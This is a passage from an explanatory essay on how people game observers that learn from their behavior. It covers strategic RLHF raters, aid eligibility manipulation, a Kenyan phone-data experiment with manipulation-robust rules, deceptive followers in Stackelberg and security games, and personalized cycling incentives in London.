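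Developers would have trouble recognizing strategic raters in existing data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a preference at all, because people invent opinions on the spot or read the same question differently. Inconsistent answers are therefore weak evidence of lying. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A filter like this would probably keep a rater with an agenda, because her answers would probably be among the most consistent.

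## Phone users in Kenya and decision rules that expect gaming

An aid agency decides about each household separately, often with the household's own behavior as the main evidence, so it can't protect itself with a median as a developer with many raters can. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) explain in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that where income is hard to observe, governments commonly choose who qualifies for help by things that are easier to see, such as whether a family owns a television. A family that knows what counts can hide the television. Economists call this gaming the rule, and here it is a form of feigned need. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), they add that low-income countries now also use machine learning and data on people's behavior to decide who gets social assistance and humanitarian aid.

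### Gaming by households, officials and borrowers

In the 1990s, Colombia began giving households a poverty score based on a census that recorded housing conditions, among other things. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found a sharp jump in the number of households exactly at the eligibility cutoff. The jump appeared when the government released the formula to local officials, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation was worth about 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

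Politicians and officials did much of this gaming, rather than the households whose need the score was meant to measure. Camacho and Conover heard only anecdotes of families hiding possessions or even borrowing children. The Colombian case is better evidence of what happens to a score once its formula becomes known than of how poor families behave.

An experiment in Indonesia by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, which Björkegren and colleagues also describe, is closer to the families' situation. Adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey. These families only had to change their answers, which took almost no effort.

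Borrowers also game lenders who judge them by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for several months. He worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Ordinary customers also adjust their behavior. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed wanting a larger loan among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account. Saving for this reason isn't necessarily deceptive, since someone with savings may be a safer borrower.

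### How far to discount

If an agency that expects gaming ignores all behavior that people can fake, it loses whatever that behavior reveals about need. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how much weight to give such behavior.

Call a household's need *n*, measured from the average, and let *x* be the sign of need that the agency observes. The agency gives aid in proportion to *x*, with a weight β. (In this section β is the weight an observer puts on behavior, not how reliably people choose.) Each unit by which a household raises *x* therefore brings it β more aid. Suppose that the cost of faking grows with the square of the distortion, so that a little pretending is easy and each further bit is harder:

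$$\text{cost} = \frac{(x-n)^2}{2g}$$

The household's gaming ability, *g*, is high if faking is easy for it. It will go on exaggerating until the next unit would cost as much as it brings, which gives

$$x = n + \beta g$$

The more the agency relies on the behavior, the more households distort it. If average gaming ability is *ḡ*, the average household exaggerates by β*ḡ*. The agency can work this out and subtract it, so the aid a household gets is

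$$y = \beta n + \beta^2 (g - \bar{g})$$

The agency wants *y* to equal *n*. If need and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first part comes from responding too little to real differences in need, and the second from giving more to households that are better at gaming.

| Weight β | Error from underreacting to need | Error from gaming | Total |
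|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A naive agency collects its data before households have any reason to game. At that point *x* equals *n*, so the agency chooses a weight of 1. Once households respond, its error is 1, no better than if it had ignored their behavior and given everyone the same amount.

The agency might then collect new data and fit the weight again. The most accurate weight is 0.5, given the gaming that a weight of 1 causes. Households game less under that weight, so the next fit gives 0.8, then 0.61, then 0.73. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, which is the most accurate weight given the gaming it causes. The error at that weight is 0.32.

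The agency can do better still by choosing 0.59 and sticking to it. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data the agency gets at that weight, so lowering it slightly adds almost no error directly. The lower weight also makes households game less, which improves the data. Even with the best weighting, the error is 0.32 under the gaming that 0.68 causes, but would be only 0.26 under the gaming that 0.59 causes. Because 0.59 is below the best weight for the improved data, the agency's error is 0.03 higher, at 0.29.

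Once households have acted on the promise of 0.59, the agency could cut its error by a further 0.03, to 0.26, by switching to 0.74, the most accurate weight for the data in hand. If households expected 0.74 from then on, they would game more and the error would rise to 0.37. If they expect the agency to keep choosing whatever weight looks best after they have acted, the weight ends up back at 0.68. The gain from discounting therefore depends on households believing that the agency will keep its promise, which is easier if a law or a published formula commits it to the weight. Commitment is harder for competing lenders. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to its rivals, so they expect a competitive market to end up at the equivalent of 0.68.

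The agency discounts signals much as parent birds do when they feed only some of the chicks that beg, but it chooses the discount deliberately and in advance.

Gaming causes errors in this model only because people differ in how well they do it. If every household had the same gaming ability, each would exaggerate by the same amount, and the agency could subtract that amount and use a weight of 1. But the households would still waste effort on gaming. The average household's wasted effort is β²*ḡ*/2, and a weight of 0.59 cuts this to about a third of its level at a weight of 1. Frankel and Kartik note that a government that counts this waste as a loss should set the weight even lower.

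The agency should also discount the behavior more when the stakes are larger. If households wanted aid so much that they gamed ten times as hard at any given weight, the best weight would be 0.16 and the error would be 0.77. The agency would then learn little from the behavior, even though it was highly informative before households had a reason to fake it.

### Paying people to look like high earners

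Real observers can choose among many behaviors, some harder to fake than others. Björkegren and colleagues built a decision rule that takes this into account and tested it on 1,557 people in Kenya with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi. The participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the center, where they filled in a survey and installed an app called Smart Sensing.

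The app ran in the background and recorded when people called and texted, which apps they used, how they charged their phones and roughly where they went, more than 1,000 measures in all. It resembled the apps Kenyans already used to borrow money, and 27 percent of adults there had an outstanding loan of this kind at the time. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to what their phone use suggested about them.

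Each Wednesday, the participants who opted in received a new "challenge" on their phones, which lasted until the following Tuesday. In control weeks, they earned a small fixed amount for taking part. In weeks with a simple challenge, they earned money for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last part of the study, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were a certain kind of person.

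One of these later challenges rewarded people for using their phones like a high earner. The ideal payment was the full 1,000 shillings for anyone at or above the 90th percentile of income, and 500 for someone earning half the 90th-percentile income. Other challenges rewarded looking intelligent, married, skilled with technology or well connected. For a yes-or-no trait such as being married, the ideal payment was 1,000 shillings or nothing. The researchers knew each participant's actual traits from the survey, a reasoning test and the first week of phone data, so they could measure how far each payment was from the ideal.

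Participants could look richer than they were, whereas an applicant for aid wants to look poorer. Both have the same incentive to misrepresent their wealth, but they may not change their behavior in the same way. Participants seemed to respond less when the researchers charged them for a behavior than when they paid them for it, although few faced charges. If people find it harder to use their phones less than to use them more, gaming an aid program may be harder than gaming a lender.

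### Measuring the cost of faking

The simple challenges were there to measure how easily people could change each behavior. The researchers drew the size of each reward at random, so differences in behavior between people with high and low rewards showed how strongly the reward affected them. They assumed the same kind of cost as in the one-signal model. For a typical participant, doing a behavior *z* more times a week than usual costs *cz*²/2 cents, so a reward of *b* cents each time will lead to *b*/*c* more of it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, list the resulting costs for more than 60 behaviors, including these:

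| Behavior | Cost *c* | Extra times a week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.03 | about 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.04 | about 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.06 | about 18 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calling or hearing from someone not in one's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

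Texts were much easier to fake than calls. Behaviors that needed a new acquaintance to cooperate were harder still, and so were patterns such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day. Some of the listed manipulation costs run into the millions, but this may only mean that the experiment detected no response, because the method pushed the estimated cost toward infinity when participants barely responded to a reward.

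Faking one behavior can change others. When the researchers paid participants for missed incoming calls, the participants also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. The method can in principle account for such links, but the researchers could not estimate most of them precisely, so they set them all to zero.

An agency without the time for 19 weeks of trial challenges could instead ask people how easy each behavior is to fake. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers, most of whom had never been to Kenya. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Yet the guesses were still useful for predicting income. In simulations with gaming, a naive rule made larger errors than a rule based on the measured difficulty, and a rule based on the guesses closed about four fifths of that gap. For predicting intelligence, the guesses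 made no real difference. One worker also spotted a loophole. If a call costs 4 cents a minute and the reward is 2 cents a second, two friends can profit by leaving the line open all day.

### Fitting a rule to behavior that has not happened yet

An ordinary decision rule weights each behavior to predict the trait as accurately as possible from existing data. The naive rules in the experiment used LASSO, a common version that penalizes large weights and so drops the least useful behaviors. The researchers set the penalty so that each rule used at most three behaviors, which made the rules easy to explain on a small screen.

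Their alternative, which they call strategy-robust, predicts the trait from the behavior that people will show once the rule is in force. It takes four steps:

1. Estimate each participant's natural behavior *x* from the weeks without incentives.
2. Estimate the cost *c* of faking each behavior from the simple challenges.
3. Estimate how much people differ in gaming ability, partly from how they rate their own technical skills and partly from how much more or less they responded than the model predicted.
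4. Choose the weights that would make the payments most accurate after everyone has gamed them.

If *y* is the ideal payment for person *i* and *j* runs over the behaviors, the last step minimizes the average of

$$\left[\,y_i - \alpha - \sum_j \beta_j\left(x_{ij} + \frac{g_i\,\beta_j}{c_j}\right)\right]^2$$

plus the LASSO penalty. The constant α corrects for the average amount of gaming. The expression in round brackets is the one-signal formula again, except that each behavior now has its own cost. The weights appear twice because they determine both the payment and the gaming. Since the researchers cannot know the gaming ability of someone they have never studied, they average over many draws from the range they observed.

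The robust rule is not strategyproof, because a participant can still earn more by faking. It allows for the faking instead of preventing it.

The two rules for income were similar but not identical:

| Behavior | Naive rule (cents each) | Robust rule (cents each) |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |

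High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent by nearly three quarters, because texts are easy to fake, but cuts the weight on calls by only 13 percent. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to fake. Ignoring evening texts, the estimated costs imply that a typical participant would send 11 fewer texts a week under the naive rule and 3 fewer under the robust one.

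LASSO's own penalty does not account for how easily people can fake each behavior. It shrinks all weights in a similar way and drops the behavior that predicts least, even if people cannot fake it. Banning the behaviors that are easiest to fake can discard useful information, since they may still improve predictions at a reduced weight. In simulations for income and intelligence, the robust rule did better than a ban.

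### Secret rules and disclosed rules

In the final weeks, the researchers randomly decided whether a participant would see how the rule worked. Those with a secret rule learned only which kind of person to resemble and how much they could earn. Those with a disclosed rule also saw the formula in plain language, for example that they would lose 1 shilling for every 10 texts they sent, and could move sliders to see how much different behavior would earn.

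People facing a secret rule were bad at guessing it. Only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behavior were in the direction that the rule rewarded. With disclosure, 75.4 percent were, though only 16.7 percent were both in the right direction and statistically significant. Björkegren and colleagues then measured accuracy as the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the payment people got and the ideal one. The table pools all the traits:

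| | Naive rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When nobody had a reason to game, robustness cost only 8 cents, or about 2 percent, and only 1 cent for income alone. In the one-signal model, an agency that uses a weight of 0.59 when nobody games has an error of 0.17 instead of zero. The loss in Kenya was probably smaller because phone use revealed little about people, so most of the error was there under either rule.

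Disclosure raised the error of the naive rules by 86 cents, or 23 percent. Switching to robust rules when disclosing limited the increase to 35 cents, or 9.3 percent. The 51-cent difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495), so the result depends on pooling many traits.

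Some participants had practiced faking the same behaviors in the simple challenges, which might have made the costs look more reliable than they would be for newcomers. Among participants without this practice, the disclosed robust rules still did better, with an error of $4.11 compared with $4.68.

However, the pooled gain may not be typical of other decisions. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that they chose traits for which the naive and robust rules differed enough to compare, which favors cases where gaming matters. They also had to compute the rules while the study was running, and later found mistakes in the calculations. These mistakes probably made the robust rules slightly worse, since the typical rule used achieved 90 percent of its possible improvement according to the final model.

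A more basic limit is that phone use explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income. That figure implies that paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of roughly $3.62 or less, compared with $3.57 for the naive income rule in control weeks. Even perfect protection against gaming could not make the payments accurate, because phone use predicts income so poorly. The experiment supports the claim that a rule can limit the damage from gaming more strongly than it supports using phone data to decide who gets money.

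The model also predicted error less accurately for the naive rules than for the robust ones. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed naive rules, compared with an actual $4.64, and $4.02 for the robust rules, compared with $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, so it doesn't need exact gaming costs. When they removed unexplained differences in gaming ability from the model, leaving only predictable shifts in behavior, it ranked the disclosed rules by accuracy no better than a model with no gaming. This fits Frankel and Kartik's argument that the harm comes from differences in how much people game rather than from the average amount.

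### Could the observer just keep the rule secret?

Secret rules produced the most accurate payments under real incentives. A secret naive rule had an error of $3.78, lower than the disclosed robust rule's error. An agency that cared only about accuracy, and could be sure of keeping its rule secret, would have little reason to disclose it.

The experiment's conditions favored secrecy, though. Once participants had seen the formula for a trait, the researchers never gave them a secret challenge for the same trait. Participants also had only a few weeks and stood to gain only a few dollars, so they had little chance or reason to work out a rule by trial and error, let alone keep up an imitation over many rounds. The man with the 30 SIM cards had months and stood to gain much more. In Colombia, the formula reached local officials, and the scores began to bunch at the threshold. Secrecy also benefits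 people with a contact in the agency or a talent for reverse engineering, because they will learn the formula first.

Secrecy can also conflict with the law. The European Union's data protection rules require organizations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. For an agency that must disclose its rule, or expects it to leak, the relevant comparison is between $4.64 and $4.13.

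Many companies combine secrecy with retraining, or refitting the rule whenever behavior changes. Retraining settled at a weight of 0.68 in the one-signal example, but it does not always settle. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three behaviors, using numbers chosen to make gaming matter a great deal. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded, compared with 7 for the robust rule. After a thousand rounds of retraining, the rules still swung back and forth, with errors of about 8,400 in one round and 1,100 in the next, even though each new rule looked accurate on the previous round's data.

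In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did much better. After about four rounds it performed almost as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse again, slightly for income and more for intelligence. A company that loses little from a few bad rounds might accept this, but an aid agency would send money to the wrong families during those rounds.

### When some people can game more easily

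A rule that is accurate on average can still treat people unfairly, because two households with the same need get different amounts of aid if one is better at faking. In the Kenyan study, people who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9 percent easier to change their behavior. Observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

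Discounting reduces this unfairness faster than it reduces the rule's response to need, because the aid formula weights need by β and gaming ability by β². Suppose two households are equally needy, but one is a standard deviation above average in gaming ability and the other a standard deviation below. The better gamer gets 2 units more aid when β is 1, but 0.7 units more when β is 0.59.

The rules for income in Kenya show the same effect. Based on the estimated costs of faking, a typical participant could raise the payment by about 5 cents by gaming the naive rule and by about 1 cent by gaming the robust one. Someone who found faking twice as easy would gain twice as much under either rule. These amounts are tiny because the stakes were small. In the model, people fake ten times as much when every payment is ten times as large, so their gains rise a hundredfold. An advantage of a few cents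 in the experiment could therefore become serious in a program that pays a family's rent.

Honest households are worse off than these comparisons suggest, because the agency subtracts the average exaggeration from everyone. If the average gaming ability is 2, a household that never fakes gets 2 units less than it should at a weight of 1, purely because others fake. At a weight of 0.59, it gets 0.7 less for this reason. The lower weight helps protect the neediest households from better gamers, but it also makes what they get depend less on their need. A household with average gaming ability whose need is 2 units above average gets only 1.18 units more than the average household.

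How much this matters depends on which households are better at gaming. If needier households are, their exaggeration carries some true information about need. In the one-signal model, the lowest error the agency can reach is 0.15 when the correlation between need and gaming ability is 0.5, about half the error when the two are unrelated. The lowest error is 0.43 when the correlation is −0.5, meaning that better-off households tend to be better at gaming. Technical skill and inside knowledge probably favor the better-off. Free time may favor the poor, since an unemployed person gives up less by waiting in line for three hours than someone who would lose a day's wages.

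An agency can use this by choosing signs of need that are easier for poor people to show than for others. The robust method does so automatically if the pattern appears in its training data, because it gives more weight to a behavior when the people who should get more also find it easier to change. It can't correct for an individual's gaming ability, because the agency doesn't know that ability when it applies the rule to someone new.

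Disclosing the decision rule with a clear explanation also helps, because it gives everyone information that only insiders would otherwise have. The sliders in the Kenyan app let people who had never heard of a regression see how much another ten calls would earn. But knowing the formula does not make faking equally easy for everyone. For example, a family can leave its television with relatives before the surveyor comes only if it has relatives nearby.

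## Travelers who imitate someone harder to persuade

A family that hides its television from a surveyor has to do so for only an afternoon. In the first section, A made two sacrifices and then benefited for as long as the helper kept serving her. In both cases the observer looks first and acts later, so a brief pretense can bring years of benefit. An observer who keeps watching removes this advantage. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that pays people to cycle and offers more to those who seem to need more persuading. A keen cyclist could get the higher payment by behaving like a committed driver, but she would have to keep driving to keep receiving it.

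Most earlier models left out at least part of this running cost, and they made learning observers look almost defenseless.

### A thief who hides what he values

The earlier models are Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower sees the plan and responds. The leader's best plan depends on what the follower wants, so she may try several plans and infer his preferences from his responses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how the follower can exploit this inference.

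Suppose a defender has one guard and two warehouses, A and B, and loses 1 if a thief robs the unguarded one. The thief gets 3 from A and 1 from B, or nothing if he runs into the guard. If the guard spends three quarters of the time at A, the thief can expect 0.75 from either warehouse. The standard theory assumes that he settles ties in the defender's favor, since she could make him prefer A by guarding it slightly less often. He therefore attacks A, and she loses 0.25 on average.

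Now suppose the thief acts as if A were worth only 1 to him. The defender infers that he values the warehouses equally, so she splits the guard's time evenly between them. The thief then attacks A and can expect 1.5, twice as much as before, while her average loss doubles to 0.5.

The thief loses some value while the defender is learning. If she tries guarding A 60 percent of the time, attacking A is worth 1.2 to him and attacking B only 0.6, but he has to attack B to keep up the pretense. Gan and colleagues leave these losses out because they expect the defender to learn quickly and the final plan to stay in place for many rounds. Under that plan, the thief loses nothing by pretending. A thief who valued the warehouses equally would be indifferent between them, so attacking A is consistent with both the false preference and the real one.

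Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the plan she would choose if she knew nothing about him and prepared for the worst. Her efforts to learn about him are then wasted. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extend the problem to Stackelberg games in general. They show that a follower who can imitate any preferences can bring about any outcome that is at least as good for the leader as the payoff she could guarantee herself without information. He does this by behaving as if he would respond harmfully to any plan she might like better, and he can compute the false preferences he needs quickly. The leader is vulnerable because she always adopts the plan that looks best, and the follower controls all the evidence about which plan that is.

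### Making the thief act the part

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender not always adopt the plan that looks best. When the thief seems to value the warehouses equally, she could guard A 50 percent of the time and B 49 percent. A thief who really valued them equally would then prefer B, so an impostor has to attack B too. He can expect 0.51 from it, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest. If the thief really does value the warehouses equally, the defender loses only 0.01 by making this change. The remedy works only if the impostor never drops the pretense. Gan and colleagues assume he won't, because dropping it would alert the defender.

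One such adjustment is not enough, because the thief could act as if A were worth 1.01 instead of 1 and still get about 1.49. The defender also cannot fix this by guarding B slightly less regardless of what she infers. Against an honest thief, she would then guard A 75 percent of the time and B 24 percent. He would attack B, and her average loss would triple from 0.25 to 0.76.

The defender therefore needs a policy that fixes a plan in advance for every type of thief she might infer. Gan and colleagues rate a policy by the ratio of the defender's payoff to what she would have got if the thief had been honest, using the worst ratio across all types. If the list of possible types is finite, their algorithm finds the best policy efficiently, and under that policy no type gains by imitating another. In simulated games with random attackers, the defender lost little by ignoring manipulation, but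 she lost much more when the list always included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to hers, since that is often the most useful type to imitate.

The outlook is worse outside security games. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* that finding even a roughly optimal policy is computationally intractable in general. They also show that a leader who ignores imitation can lose almost everything she could have gained by planning for it. But imitation is sometimes harmless. In one example, each player is tempted to cheat, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. A follower who acts as if he enjoys cooperating reassures the leader, who then cooperates too, and both do better than if he had been honest.

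### What a pretense gains and what it costs

In the model by Araldo and colleagues, each round begins with the regulator offering to pay a traveler if she cycles, and she then chooses how to travel. The regulator has a short list of profiles, such as cyclist and driver, and knows how often each would cycle at a given payment. It finds the profile that best fits the traveler's choices so far and offers the payment it has announced for that profile. It sets each payment to minimize the combined burden of pollution, congestion and public spending.

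A cyclist who imitates a driver is pretending to need a larger incentive to cycle. If she succeeds, the regulator pays her more per bike trip, and she makes fewer bike trips.

Araldo and colleagues divide the effect of imitation into two parts. The cost of faking is her loss in a round from choosing as a driver would, at the payments she would have received as an honest cyclist. The gain from manipulation is the value to her of the higher payments that her driving brings. Imitation pays in round *t* only if the gain is larger than the cost, and Araldo and colleagues prove that

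$$\text{gain} \le R\sqrt{\frac{(t-1)\,IE}{2}}$$

Here *R* is the difference between what an imitator can expect from a round at the highest payment and at the lowest. *IE*, the intensity of elicitation, measures how much a single choice can reveal about which profile she is following. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are) between her honest chance of cycling and the chance under the profile she imitates, at the payment where they differ most. If she would honestly cycle half the time and imitates someone who cycles 40 percent of the time, *IE* is about 0.02.

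By round *t* the regulator has seen *t* − 1 choices, so the total evidence is at most (*t* − 1)·*IE*. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on how much imitation can change the probability of each payment. Multiplying that limit by *R* gives the limit on the gain.

If *C* is the smallest cost of faking at any of the payments, imitation cannot pay as long as

$$t < 1 + \frac{2}{IE}\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^2$$

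With *IE* = 0.02 and *C* equal to half of *R*, the right-hand side is 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26, so imitation cannot be profitable before round 26. In round 26 the limit on the gain reaches half of *R*, which equals the cost. From then on the theorem no longer rules out a profit, although imitation may still lose money. If *C* is a quarter of *R*, the theorem rules out a profit for only the first seven rounds.

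If *C* is greater than *R*, however, the guarantee never expires and imitation never pays. An imitator can at most get the highest payment instead of the lowest in every round, so her gain per round never exceeds *R*, even though the square root keeps growing.

### When uncertainty protects the observer

A smaller *IE* makes the guarantee last longer. Araldo and colleagues conclude that a regulator that has trouble telling profiles apart may benefit from this uncertainty. It will make more mistakes about honest travelers, but a manipulator will also need longer to convince it. The helper in the first section had the same protection against A when it assumed people choose unreliably.

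But whether uncertainty helps depends on its source. Suppose the regulator records only every second trip. Evidence then builds up half as fast, while the imitator still has to keep up the imitation on every trip because she doesn't know which ones are recorded. The guarantee in the example lasts about 50 rounds instead of 25.

Uncertainty gives no such protection if it arises because the two profiles behave alike. Suppose the cyclist who honestly rides half the time imitates someone who rides 45 percent of the time rather than someone who rides 40 percent. *IE* falls from 0.02 to 0.005, which alone would make the guarantee last four times as long. But she gives up only half as many bike trips, so *C* also halves, which cuts the guarantee's length to a quarter. If *R* stays about the same, the two effects cancel. A regulator can therefore protect itself by collecting less evidence or reacting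 to it more slowly, much as an aid agency can by committing to a reduced weight, but not by making the profiles more alike.

### Cyclists and drivers in London

Araldo and colleagues tested their argument in a simulation based on London travel diaries from 2012 to 2015. They fitted three profiles to about 34,000 trips by bike, public transport or car. To keep the payments realistic, they matched the payment for drivers to a Norwegian field experiment that paid people 2 kroner per kilometer cycled. They simulated 100 runs of 18 trips each, in which a cyclist either behaved honestly or imitated one of the other profiles.

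| | Cyclist | Public transport user | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trips by bike without payment | 52.4% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Payment per bike trip | £0 | £0.15 | £0.91 |
| Share of trips by bike with payment | 52.4% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Cyclist's average gain per trip from imitating this profile, instant inference | – | £0.08 | £0.55 |
| Cyclist's average gain per trip from imitating this profile, gradual inference | – | −£0.16 | −£0.16 |

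With instant inference, the regulator accepts whatever profile the traveler declares, and a cyclist who claims to be a driver makes about £10 over 18 trips. With gradual inference, the regulator learns from her choices instead, and she loses nearly £3. Araldo and colleagues conclude that earlier research was too pessimistic about personalized incentives.

However, the comparison changes both whether the impostor has to act like the type she imitates and whether losses during learning are counted. Under instant inference, she declares herself a driver and then cycles as often as she likes. Under gradual inference, she has to travel like a driver. Araldo and colleagues attribute the instant version to earlier work by Gan and colleagues, Birmpas and colleagues, and others, but the followers in those models also have to keep responding like the type they imitate. The earlier models leave out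 only the losses during learning.

In London, having to behave like a driver matters far more than how fast the regulator learns. Araldo and colleagues calculate that a cyclist who imitates a driver would still lose 13 pence a trip in the long run, once she has completely fooled the regulator. She receives the 91-pence payment only when she cycles, which is on fewer than 5 percent of her trips, so she gains an average of 4 pence a trip. To get it, she gives up cycling on about 48 percent of her trips. Cycling is worth 36 pence more to her than the alternatives, so she loses an average of 17 pence a trip.

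The payment raises drivers' cycling by only one percentage point, so anyone who imitates a driver seldom collects it, which makes it hard to exploit. If the regulator offered drivers £4, the fitted model implies that they would cycle on about 10 percent of their trips. A cyclist who had convinced the regulator that she was a driver would then be 26 pence a trip better off than an honest one. Imitation becomes profitable in the long run at about £2.40. A city that wanted to change many more people's habits would therefore face a greater risk from imitators than the simulation suggests.

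The result also depends heavily on the fitted cyclist's 36-pence preference for cycling. Araldo and colleagues required this preference to be at least 15 pence so that one profile would favor cycling. If the true figure were 15 pence, the long-run loss from imitating a driver would fall from 13 pence to about 3 pence a trip.

The model may also understate the loss from imitation because it assumes that travelers learn the unpredictable part of a trip's value only after choosing. Travelers know in advance about some of the things that make their choices look random to a regulator, such as rain or a heavy bag. An honest cyclist can ride on the good days and take the bus on the bad ones, while an imitator has to give up most of the good days. If travelers could foresee the entire unpredictable part, the loss from imitating a driver would be nearly £2 a trip with the same fitted numbers.

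The simulation fitted its profiles to real trips, but the travelers in the data had no incentive to mislead anyone. So it shows whether a particular kind of imitation would benefit travelers in one city, but not what they would try if a regulator made them such an offer.

### A cyclist who changes her act

Araldo and colleagues assume that an impostor picks one profile and follows it in every round, because most people can't plan elaborate sequences of choices. But a simple change of behavior is enough to beat the regulator in their simulation.

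Suppose a cyclist leaves her bike at home on the first trip. This fits the driver profile slightly better than the public transport profile and much better than the cyclist profile, so the regulator offers her 91 pence for the next trip, and she cycles. She has given up 36 pence to gain 91, which puts her 55 pence ahead of someone who cycled both times. Honest cyclists leave their bikes at home on 48 percent of trips, so nearly half of them would get the same offer by accident.

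She can't easily repeat the trick. After her bike trip, the regulator classifies her as a cyclist. Three more trips without a bike would change that, but it would then classify her as a public transport user, because drivers cycle slightly less than public transport users do, and she would get only 15 pence. She would need more than 20 further trips without a bike before it took her for a driver again. The regulator's long memory therefore limits the damage, although a traveler who could open new accounts, like the borrower with 30 SIM cards, could start over each time.

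A more capable manipulator could plan over many rounds. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who chooses a new target each round and a defender who updates her beliefs about him by Bayes' rule. The attacker sometimes accepts a worse target early on to mislead her. In the experiments, this deception significantly helped him and hurt her when she took his attacks at face value. Both effects were much smaller when her strategy allowed for deception.

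An observer can also discourage such plans by responding late. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider an agent who values a payoff in the next round at only γ times the same payoff now, where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that nothing the agent does can affect the observer's behavior until *D* rounds later, and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The most that a false choice can bring is then 1 in every round after the delay, which is worth

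$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \gamma^{D+2} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent will never sacrifice more than this in a single round. The limit holds however cleverly the agent varies its behavior, so it covers the plans that Araldo and colleagues rule out by assumption. Small lies may still benefit the agent, so Haghtalab and colleagues pair the delay with learning methods that tolerate small errors in the agent's responses.

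The necessary delay grows quickly with the agent's patience. To keep sacrifices below a tenth of the largest possible payoff, an observer needs a delay of 44 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 688 rounds if γ is 0.99. At two trips a day, 688 trips take almost a year, and an honest driver would have to wait that long for the regulator to offer her the payment meant for drivers.

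## A buyer who hides a preference and a seller who stops believing

The London regulator compared each traveler's choices with a list of profiles, but it never considered that a cyclist might be driving to earn a higher payment. An observer can allow for this by working out how someone would behave if he knew what she would infer from his choices. Experienced house sellers, for example, stick to their price when buyers feign indifference. The person being observed may then realize that the observer is allowing for his deception, and change his behavior again. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) followed this reasoning through five levels in a simulated market.

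### An apple, an orange and a price

A buyer enters a corridor with an apple at one end and an orange at the other. He walks to one of them and eats it. The seller sees his choice and knows how far he walked, but she doesn't know his tastes. She then sets a price for each fruit, and he has to buy one of them. If fruit *i* is worth *r*(*i*) to him, lies *d*(*i*) steps away and later costs *m*(*i*), and he eats fruit *i*₁ first and buys fruit *i*₃ in the third stage, his total payoff is

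$$[r(i_1) - d(i_1)] + [r(i_3) - m(i_3)]$$

The seller's payoff is the price of the fruit he buys. To keep the game simple, the two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. A buyer who values the apple at 7 therefore values the orange at 3, and a seller who raises the price of one fruit has to lower the price of the other. The buyer and seller meet only once, and she initially considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely.

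### Five levels of reasoning

The naive buyer treats each choice separately. Apart from some randomness, he walks to the apple whenever it is worth more to him than the distance. The trusting seller assumes all buyers choose this way and uses inverse reinforcement learning. If a buyer walks 8 steps to the apple, she infers that it is worth at least 8 to him and sets its price just below that.

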